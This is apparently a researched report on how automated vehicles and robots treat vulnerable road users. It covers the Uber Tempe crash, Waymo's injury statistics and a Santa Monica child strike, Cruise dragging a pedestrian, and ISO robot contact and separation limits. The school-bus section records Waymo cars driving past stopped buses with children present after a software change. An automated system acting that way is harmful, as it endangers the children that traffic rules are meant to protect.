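Age is even harder to judge from an image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system whose estimates of children's ages were off by an average of 4.6 years on one test set. Brightening the images lowered its estimates by 0.8 to 1.8 years, and the system could not handle the youngest children. A car needs only a rough estimate of age. An error of 4.6 years would seldom lead it to classify a six-year-old as an adult, but could easily do so with a 14-year-old.

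### Why children and wheelchair users are hard to predict

Developers usually train prediction software to make its average error as small as possible, which gives rare groups little influence. Suppose 3% of the people in the training data are children, and the software's predictions are off by an average of 0.5 m for adults and 1 m for children. A change that reduces the error for adults by 2 cm and increases it for children by 60 cm still lowers the overall average, so training would favour it.

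The groups also move differently. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) reviews research which found that children accept shorter gaps in traffic and behave less predictably, while older people walk more slowly and take longer to decide. It adds that several major driving datasets have no age labels, so developers cannot easily check how well their software predicts children's movements. A wheelchair user gives none of the cues that software can learn from the way people move their legs when walking, and may enter the road because the pavement is blocked or has no ramp.

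Even a correct label may do little to help a machine predict where a particular wheelchair user will go. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 135 people with mobility aids looked at photographs of pavement barriers and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of people with the same aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. Where manual wheelchair users were split over an obstacle, a car that predicted the same path for all of them would be wrong about many.

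### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her in good time. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), they first did so 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such people would cross only if it had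 tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car hit her at 63 km/h. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h, ignoring the time braking force takes to build up. On the pooled curve from Hussain and colleagues, that lowers the risk of death from about 60% to 4%.

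The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's impaired crossing as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test system. In a later track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

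Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake even when braking can only soften the impact. None of these changes requires the car to recognise people better.

### Two ways to set the margin

One design classifies people and then adapts to them. In Pu and colleagues' system, one AI model describes the camera image in words, and another infers the pedestrian's age group and whether they will let the car pass. If the pedestrian seems unlikely to yield, the car brakes at set distances, which are 1.4 times as long for children and 1.2 times as long for people over 65 as for other adults.

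They tested it in 60 simulated encounters for each age group and counted a conflict whenever the car came within two seconds of a collision. Using the longer distances instead of the adult distances cut conflicts from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for older people. The simulated children followed the same default walking program as everyone else, so the test shows the benefit of braking earlier but not whether the system can handle how children behave.

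The design also depends on labelling people correctly and early enough. Its gentlest braking for a child should begin 26 m away, but the software does not try to identify the child until the car is within 15 m. Among people who did not yield, it wrongly predicted that 3 of 40 children and 1 of 40 adults would, and it applied no extra braking in those cases. On real footage from Toronto, it judged intent correctly for 6 of 8 children and all 8 adults, but this sample is too small to establish a difference.

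Alternatively, the machine can assume that it faces the most vulnerable person who could plausibly be there until the evidence shows otherwise. A car would start with the distances meant for a child and shorten them only once it was confident that the person was an adult. A classification failure would then usually delay the car rather than endanger the person. In Tempe, a car following this rule would have treated the unidentified object as a person who might keep walking. The car was still about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact and needed about 28 m to brake to a stop.

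How confident the car must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the person is vulnerable, c the cost of slowing down needlessly, and L the loss that slowing avoids, on average, when the person is vulnerable. Slowing wastes (1 − p)c on average, while carrying on loses pL. The car should therefore slow down when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + L)

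The threshold is 1% if L is 99 times c, and 10% if L is only 9 times c. L already accounts for most children at the kerb never stepping out, so it is much smaller on a wide pavement behind a fence than on a narrow one beside fast traffic.

Children made up 2.9% of the pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled in ordinary traffic. That is above the 1% threshold, so a car that knew nothing else about a pedestrian should slow down. On such a street, an "adult" label would bring the probability that the pedestrian is a child below 1% if the software gave that label to nearly all adults and to fewer than a third of children. Near a school, where perhaps 30% of pedestrians are children, the software could mislabel at most about 2.4% of children and still meet the threshold. Researchers would struggle to demonstrate that with existing data, because even a perfect score on the 71 children in the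 night images would leave an error rate of 4% statistically plausible.

The formula probably sets the threshold too high, because it counts slowing down for an adult as pure waste, even though adults are also safer at lower speeds. It also assumes that all vulnerable people need the same response. A cautious car has to leave room for a child, who might run into the road at 10 km/h, but wait for someone with a walker, who needs almost nine seconds to cross a 7 m street at 0.8 metres per second.

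Where people walk close to traffic, it seems better for a car to assume that each person is vulnerable and use classification mainly to reduce the margin. No margin protects someone the car has not detected, so the car also needs to drive slowly wherever people are likely to be, even when it detects no one.

### Privacy and discrimination

A fleet that labels pedestrians by age or disability could record where disabled people live and when children walk home alone. Chatbots that estimate their users' ages raise a similar worry, but those users have chosen to use the service. A car that assumes vulnerability by default needs less of this information. It still has to judge whether someone is clearly an adult without mobility difficulties, but it can do so on board and delete the result within seconds. Sensors can also collect less data. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions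 for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset, showing people with mobility aids, that uses depth images partly to protect privacy.

Classification errors can also discriminate. If software recognises wheelchairs much better than canes, two people who both need more time to cross will get different protection. Under the default rule, a cane user loses the extra time only if the software is wrongly confident that they don't need it. The rule also makes it easier to comply with the German ban on weighing personal features, since the planner doesn't need to hold a label for age or disability when a crash is unavoidable.

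Testing is harder to reconcile with privacy, because nobody can calculate a miss rate for children without knowing which pedestrians are children. Researchers can limit the intrusion by labelling a fixed set of test images instead of people in live traffic, and by blurring faces, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Filming only people who consent protects privacy further, but it can leave out those who matter most to the test, as it did when students stood in for cane users in Montréal.

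## How have automated vehicles treated vulnerable road users so far?

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its driverless cars' crash rate. Its cars are in far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians per mile than human drivers. But crash counts don't show how much room the cars leave people, and they omit dangerous moments without a collision, such as the many times Waymo's cars have illegally passed a stopped school bus.

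### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts the crashes that injured somebody, whoever was at fault, and compares that count with a human benchmark, which estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table shows how many fewer injury crashes Waymo's cars had than the benchmark in its last three data releases.

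| Data up to | Driverless miles | Pedestrian injury crashes | Cyclist injury crashes | Motorcyclist injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 62 fewer (−92%) | 39 fewer (−85%) | 25 fewer (−81%) |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 76 fewer (−93%) | 48 fewer (−84%) | 32 fewer (−84%) |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 87 fewer (−93%) | 56 fewer (−86%) | 36 fewer (−82%) |

The number of avoided crashes has risen with mileage, while the percentage reductions have hardly changed. They were similar in a peer-reviewed study that Waymo researchers published in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. Semafor's *Waymo's driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025) reports that the study found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

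The crash counts are small. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark. Even if the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 97% because of chance.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the expected number of injury crashes in five steps:

1. It takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. That excludes motorways.
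2. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars belong to the human group, but a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
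4. It raises the human injury figures, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Every 100 recorded crashes become about 147.
5. It multiplies the resulting rate by the miles its own cars have driven.

The third step makes the benchmark change as the fleet spreads. The benchmark for human drivers fell from about 39 pedestrian injury crashes per 100 million miles in the release for December 2025 to 34 in the release for June 2026, probably because Waymo had moved into places where fewer people walk.

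Waymo counts its own crashes more strictly, which slightly biases the comparison against it. It includes any alleged injury, however minor, and in October 2024 it also began searching crash descriptions for injuries of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

Other choices in the comparison may favour Waymo. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. It also includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, a standard that Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) criticises in its title. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The age of human drivers' cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than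 all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

### What independent researchers found

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles for the insurer-funded IIHS. They read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

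Their results for vulnerable road users are much less clear. At the human crash rate, Waymo would have had about four crashes with pedestrians and two or three with motorcyclists. It had one of each. It also had three with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's figures for these groups.

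The human rates from Teoh and colleagues also allow a tougher test of Waymo's newer data, because the study did not correct for unreported crashes and covered whole urban areas, including suburbs where Waymo did not operate. The last column below applies those rates to 271.3 million miles. The column before it keeps Waymo's benchmark but removes the correction for unreported crashes.

| Injured road user | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, no correction for unreported crashes | Expected, IIHS human rates |
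|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 63 | 23 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 44 | 14 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 29 | 14 |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, since Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, and the IIHS rates come from earlier years and exclude Atlanta. Even so, 7 pedestrian crashes instead of 23 is a reduction of about 70%, far too large to be chance. The differences for cyclists and motorcyclists could be chance on this benchmark. Waymo's benefit to pedestrians is well supported, but its benefit to cyclists and motorcyclists is less certain, and the estimated number of injuries prevented depends heavily on the benchmark.

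Waymo's overall injury rate is low partly because some of its cars are empty. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause injury. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, because a pedestrian is as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

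Human drivers seem to cause most of the serious crashes that Waymo's cars still have. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In six of those, the Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

### Other companies

Researchers can count other operators' crashes but usually cannot calculate rates. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported to the police. Two involved pedestrians, one involved a cyclist and one involved a motorcyclist. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10 reportable crashes in total, including those with a person supervising the car. Without mileage data, researchers cannot tell whether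 these counts are high or low.

Jang tried to avoid the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The study covers 2,450 incidents from all American operators and compares those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. A smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes involved turning across oncoming traffic, and a smaller share involved only one vehicle. Neither finding concerns pedestrians or cyclists, and a company with a typical mix of crashes could still have far too many of them.

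The companies also write the crash reports themselves. When Jang used an AI model to extract facts from these reports, it identified the automated vehicle as the striking party in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang attributes this to how operators describe their crashes.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is also examining whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. Speeding there would put children at greater risk even if no car had hit one.

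### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. This protects even a child who runs into the road without looking, because traffic should already be stopped.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software then sometimes determined that a car was blocking a bus, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

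Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so. Education Week (2026) reports that a district also urged bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop, whereas the European expert group recommended that vehicles adapt to vulnerable people.

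Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The remote worker should have provided extra protection, but their mistake set a correctly stopped car moving again.

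NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the fix. Those incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced violations. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so most violations could have come after the fix even if it had halved their rate. The fleet also grew and schools had started looking for violations, which could have raised the later count.

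It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars pass school buses more often than human drivers do. In the January incident, five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people commit the same offence before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. Because no collision occurred, Waymo's crash record does not show how often its cars passed school buses.

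### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by Land Line. NHTSA recorded her injuries as minor.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. The company estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both figures are right, the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at the human driver's speed.

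This comparison is mostly about reaction time and seems to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed, although a careful person might have driven more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also warns that the comparison is less simple than it looks. But many drivers would have been going faster. An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* points out that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones.

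A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, according to NTSB findings quoted by Santa Monica Lookout. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (17² − 6²), while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 225 (15²). The same braking would therefore have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance.

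NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses on the car's choice of speed. The regulator is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. It is also checking whether the car kept to posted speed limits and how it behaved after the impact.

### The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged

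An automated car's behavior after an impact can matter as much as its behavior before one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Teoh and colleagues note that this probably injured her further.

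Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a stopped car in the road is a hazard to others. It was disastrous here because the software did not recognise that someone was under the car. As with the school buses, a rule for clearing the way made the car move when a person nearby needed it to stay still. The car would have stayed where it was if it had assumed by default that someone vulnerable might be nearby.

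Cruise did not fully report the crash to NHTSA, which led to a consent order. The company took all its driverless cars off the road, and the programme later shut down.

### Safer, but with more room?

Waymo's data provide good evidence that pedestrians are safer around its automated cars than around human drivers. The evidence for cyclists and motorcyclists is weaker but still favourable, and there is hardly any evidence for other companies' cars. Pedestrians can be safer around automated cars even if the cars give them no more margin than anyone else.

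The data do not show whether Waymo's cars leave vulnerable people extra room. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, while sideswipes and junction crashes between vehicles that caused injuries fell by 94%, from an expected 472 to 27. Injury crashes of all kinds fell by only 82%, but that figure includes many cases in which somebody drove into the back of a Waymo, which the Waymo can do little to prevent. People in cars seem to have gained about as much as pedestrians did, and constant attention and fast braking could produce both results without the cars giving anyone extra room.

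Waymo's published figures also combine all pedestrians into one group. Research detectors miss children more often than adults, so the benefit for children could be smaller than the average, and seven crashes are far too few to tell.

Measuring the safety margin the cars leave requires data on speeds and distances, but Waymo's public files cover only crashes and miles driven. That margin may already be changing. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the cars, once known for being overly polite, now drive in a more "confidently assertive" way in cities such as San Francisco. If that means passing cyclists more closely, the difference could take tens of millions of miles to appear in the injury figures.

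## What limits apply to robots that can touch people?

The most detailed limits on how hard a robot may touch someone come from factory safety standards. These limits are based partly on tests of how much pressure healthy adults can take before it hurts. There are no comparable agreed figures for children, frail older people or people with reduced sensation, who are more likely to meet robots at home, in care homes or on the pavement.

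In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One of its two main methods, *speed and separation monitoring*, requires a moving robot to stop before anyone can reach it. The other, *power and force limiting*, lets the robot touch people but restricts how hard it can press or hit them.

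### Keeping a protective distance

The robot must stay far enough away to stop in time even if the person keeps walking towards it. The specification adds up six parts:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues calculated this distance in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) for a KUKA robot arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop.

| Part | What it allows for | Distance |
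|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person walks at 1.6 m/s for 0.53 seconds | 0.85 m |
| S_r | The arm keeps moving at full speed while it reacts | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm keeps moving while it brakes | 0.22 m |
| C | A hand reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it | 0 |
| Z_d and Z_r | The measured positions of the person and the arm are slightly wrong | About 0 |
| Total | | 1.17 m |

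Some of these figures are less cautious than they could be. Svarny and colleagues used the arm's average speed during braking, and acknowledged that the specification is more conservative. Using the full speed would raise the total to 1.38 m. They also left camera error out of this sum, although they later added 11 to 16 cm for parts of the body and the arm's tip that stick out beyond the points the camera tracks. Bricher and Müller (2025) tested a similar camera in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* and found depth errors of up to about 15 cm within 4 m. Beyond 5 m, errors could exceed half a metre.

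The assumed walking speed is a bigger problem outside a factory. If the robot cannot measure how fast someone is moving, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2 m/s when the person is closer than half a metre. A child running at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) would cover 1.47 m while the KUKA arm reacted and stopped, so the arm would need a separation distance of 1.79 m instead of 1.17 m.

### Limiting the force of a contact

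To find a safe contact speed, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. As the robot pushes in, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and the force is greatest at that moment. Setting the energy stored in the tissue equal to the most it can take without pain gives

½μv² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

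where v is the highest permitted speed, F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The *reduced mass*, μ, combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Svarny and colleagues calculated how fast a KUKA arm may move if it could hit a person's chest. The arm's moving parts weigh 23.9 kg, and the specification counts half of that as the robot's effective mass when it carries nothing. The chest counts as 40 kg, which makes the reduced mass 9.2 kg. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a permitted force of 240 newtons on one square centimetre, the arm may move at 0.50 m/s, less than a third of the assumed walking speed.

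The other figures below come from changing one feature of that example at a time. They show how the formula behaves and are not limits from any standard.

| Person hit in the chest | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Adult who can be pushed back | 0.50 m/s |
| Adult pinned against a wall | 0.22 m/s |
| Adult who can bear only half the pressure | 0.25 m/s |
| Child with an effective chest mass of 15 kg and an adult's tolerance | 0.59 m/s |

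The specification allows at least twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second as in a sustained one, so the limit for a pinned adult is at most half the limit for a brief contact. A pinned body also cannot move away, so its tissue has to absorb all the robot's energy. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the specification adjusts only for the duration of contact, and they recommend also adjusting for the extra energy absorbed. The energy adjustment matters most for light body parts, such as a hand trapped against a table. It could also matter for a wheelchair user with the brakes on, who has less room to recoil than a standing worker.

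*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the permitted force on the back of the hand as 280 newtons in the first half-second of contact and 140 newtons after that. Using the same limits, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculated that one industrial arm could move at 0.26 m/s if it could not trap anyone, but only 0.13 m/s if it could.

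The formula lets the robot move faster towards the child than towards the adult, which seems wrong. It does so because a lighter body gives way more easily, so the tissue is compressed less. But the child would be pushed back at 0.26 m/s, more than twice as fast as the adult. The formula doesn't account for the fall that may follow, which could be more dangerous than the impact for an 80-year-old.

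A person's height can also affect how well these limits protect them. The specification forbids a moving robot from touching a person's head, so Svarny and colleagues programmed their robot arm to slow down near the upper body and stop near the head. A seated wheelchair user's head is roughly as high as a standing adult's chest. A robot that identified heads by height alone could hit a wheelchair user in the face at a speed meant for a worker's chest.

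The limit also depends on what the robot is holding. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a robot touching someone with a quarter of a square centimetre may move only a quarter as fast as one touching them with a full square centimetre. A care robot holding a fork would have to move very slowly, or keep the fork away from the person until they were ready to eat.

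### The 2025 revision

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, the second part now includes the 2016 contact limits, unchanged, in an annex. The revision also applies the term "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool, the task and the surroundings, rather than to a robot by itself. That is an improvement, because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when fitted with a blade. The first part covers the robot itself, and its changes include a new test of the maximum force that some robot arms can exert, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

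The revised standard still applies to workplaces and excludes uses "when the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). A company that applies the standard's contact limits to a robot in a shop or a care home is therefore using them outside their scope.

### Whose pain set the limits?

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pain thresholds behind many of these limits. They pressed a probe against 29 places on each volunteer's body with steadily increasing force until the volunteer felt pain. The volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by the German accident insurers who paid for the study. Fifty-seven were men and 40 were metalworkers.

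Even in this group, pain tolerance varied a lot. Half the volunteers felt pain in the pad of the index finger at 58 newtons or less, but the most sensitive tenth felt it by 35 newtons and the least sensitive tenth only above 102. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force. ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. Injuries were rare, with 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are safe for healthy people but "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

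The study also supports only some of the limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the study applies when a fairly sharp part of a robot clamps the body. The limits for impacts and for pinching by blunt surfaces are preliminary estimates from earlier literature. DGUV (2019) also describes most of the specification's limits as provisional, and reports three further volunteer studies meant to refine them.

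Later research has not always included weaker people. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of Korean adults, accepted only people aged 19 to 59 and excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, or a disease of the nerves, muscles or bones. These exclusions make sense in a pain experiment, but they remove many of the people a care robot would serve.

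It would be risky to conclude from the Mainz study that the same limits would suit older people. Age made little difference to pain in the study, but nobody in it was over 66, and the researchers measured pain rather than injury. Healthy adults usually feel pain well before pressure injures them, so a pain limit gives them some margin of safety. Someone with brittle bones or fragile skin may have a much smaller margin, even if pressure hurts them no sooner.

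Limits are harder to set for people with reduced sensation. A person with nerve damage from diabetes might notice pain only at a high force, so a limit based on pain would let a robot press them harder. They might also fail to pull away or call for help. Their limits need to be based on evidence about injury, which researchers can't ethically obtain by hurting volunteers. Zanella and colleagues note that early robotics research borrowed injury thresholds from car safety, but those thresholds concern irreversible damage, which is far more harm than anyone should accept from a household robot.

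### Robots at home and in care

Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability" but states that no comprehensive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits existed for impacts. ISO said a future edition would include fuller data on children, older people and pregnant women.

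Until then, manufacturers had to assess the risk themselves and account for differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition, as well as sudden movements, such as someone jumping in front of the robot. A manufacturer that used numbers from elsewhere had to show that they were appropriate. This gave a careful company good reason to add a safety margin for a frail user, but two companies could set very different limits for the same person.

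The revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those used by businesses. A draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), keeps a 2014 footnote saying that manufacturers should consider whether certain figures suit older people and children. One of the standards the footnote applies to covers how fast people are assumed to approach machines, and that assumption fails for a running child.

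IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update still sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers that a serious gap. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics*, listed the update as a final draft awaiting approval. It may since have been published, because the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

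### Robots that fall when the power goes off

In danger, an ordinary robot arm can simply stop, and its brakes hold it still. A humanoid robot standing on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the joints can give way and the robot may fall on the person who pressed the button.

If a robot 1.7 m tall and weighing 60 kg toppled like a rigid pole, the fall would release about 500 joules and its head would reach the floor at about 25 km/h. By comparison, the KUKA arm's effective mass carries 1.5 joules at its permitted speed of 0.50 m/s. A real robot might crumple and land less hard, but it could still hit anyone within 1.7 m, including someone standing at the arm's protective distance of 1.17 m. A worker might jump clear, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame probably would not.

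The robot therefore needs enough power and control to crouch or sit down before it switches off. It also needs a backup plan for when that fails, such as keeping people out of the area where it could fall. Slowing the arms does little to reduce this risk, because most of the energy in a fall comes from the robot's height and weight.

ISO had no standard published or in development for self-balancing industrial robots when the industry proposed one, ISO 25785-1. By June 2026, the proposal had become a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. According to ISO's entry for the draft, *Robotics*, it covers robots with legs or balancing wheels, which could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For robots elsewhere, the entry refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

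A broader standard is further away. ISO's *Robotics* (2026) describes a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, and acknowledges that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots. The standard for balancing robots excludes homes and the standard for service robots sets no contact limits, so for now neither provides limits for a humanoid in a family home.

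### Delivery robots on the pavement

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 also leaves out self-driving cargo carriers, which have a separate standard, and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. Much of what a delivery robot may do on a pavement therefore depends on local and state law.

These robots can endanger people without touching them. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. The lights were about to change, so she had to force her chair up the kerb beside it. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robot trial, which later resumed. An industrial robot should stop near a person, but this robot endangered Ackerman by stopping where it blocked her way off the road.

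In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood filmed a Serve Robotics delivery robot that cut in front of him and stopped, and the two collided. A blind pedestrian may have even less warning, because a quiet robot is hard to hear and a white cane detects obstacles only a step or two ahead.

Governments have set very different limits. San Francisco's 2017 rules limited test robots to 3 mph (5 km/h), made them yield to pedestrians and required a human operator within 30 feet (9 m). A 2020 Pennsylvania law also requires robots to yield, but allows them to weigh up to 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo and travel at up to 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas. Toronto's council banned robots from pavements in 2021 after disability advocates warned that they endangered people who could not see or avoid them.

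The two American speed limits would affect a child very differently. If a 35 kg robot hit a 25 kg child at 3 mph and the two moved on together, the child would be pushed at about 3 km/h. The heaviest and fastest robot that Pennsylvania allows would push the child at nearly 18 km/h.

Requiring robots to move slowly or yield would not have cleared the ramp in Pittsburgh. A robot 55 cm wide that stops in the middle of a 1.5 m pavement leaves less than 50 cm on each side, about half of what a wheelchair user needs. If it stops at the edge, it leaves 95 cm, which is just enough. Cities could therefore require robots to leave room for a wheelchair to pass and to stay off kerb ramps unless they can move off them at once.

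## What happens when strong software agents bargain with weak ones?

A user whose software agent is weaker than the other side's usually gets a somewhat worse price, and may never find out. The weakest agents also sometimes accept deals that lose their users money outright. Simple checks can block many of these losses. Making a strong agent settle for less is harder to justify, because its user would get a worse deal.

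### Project Deal

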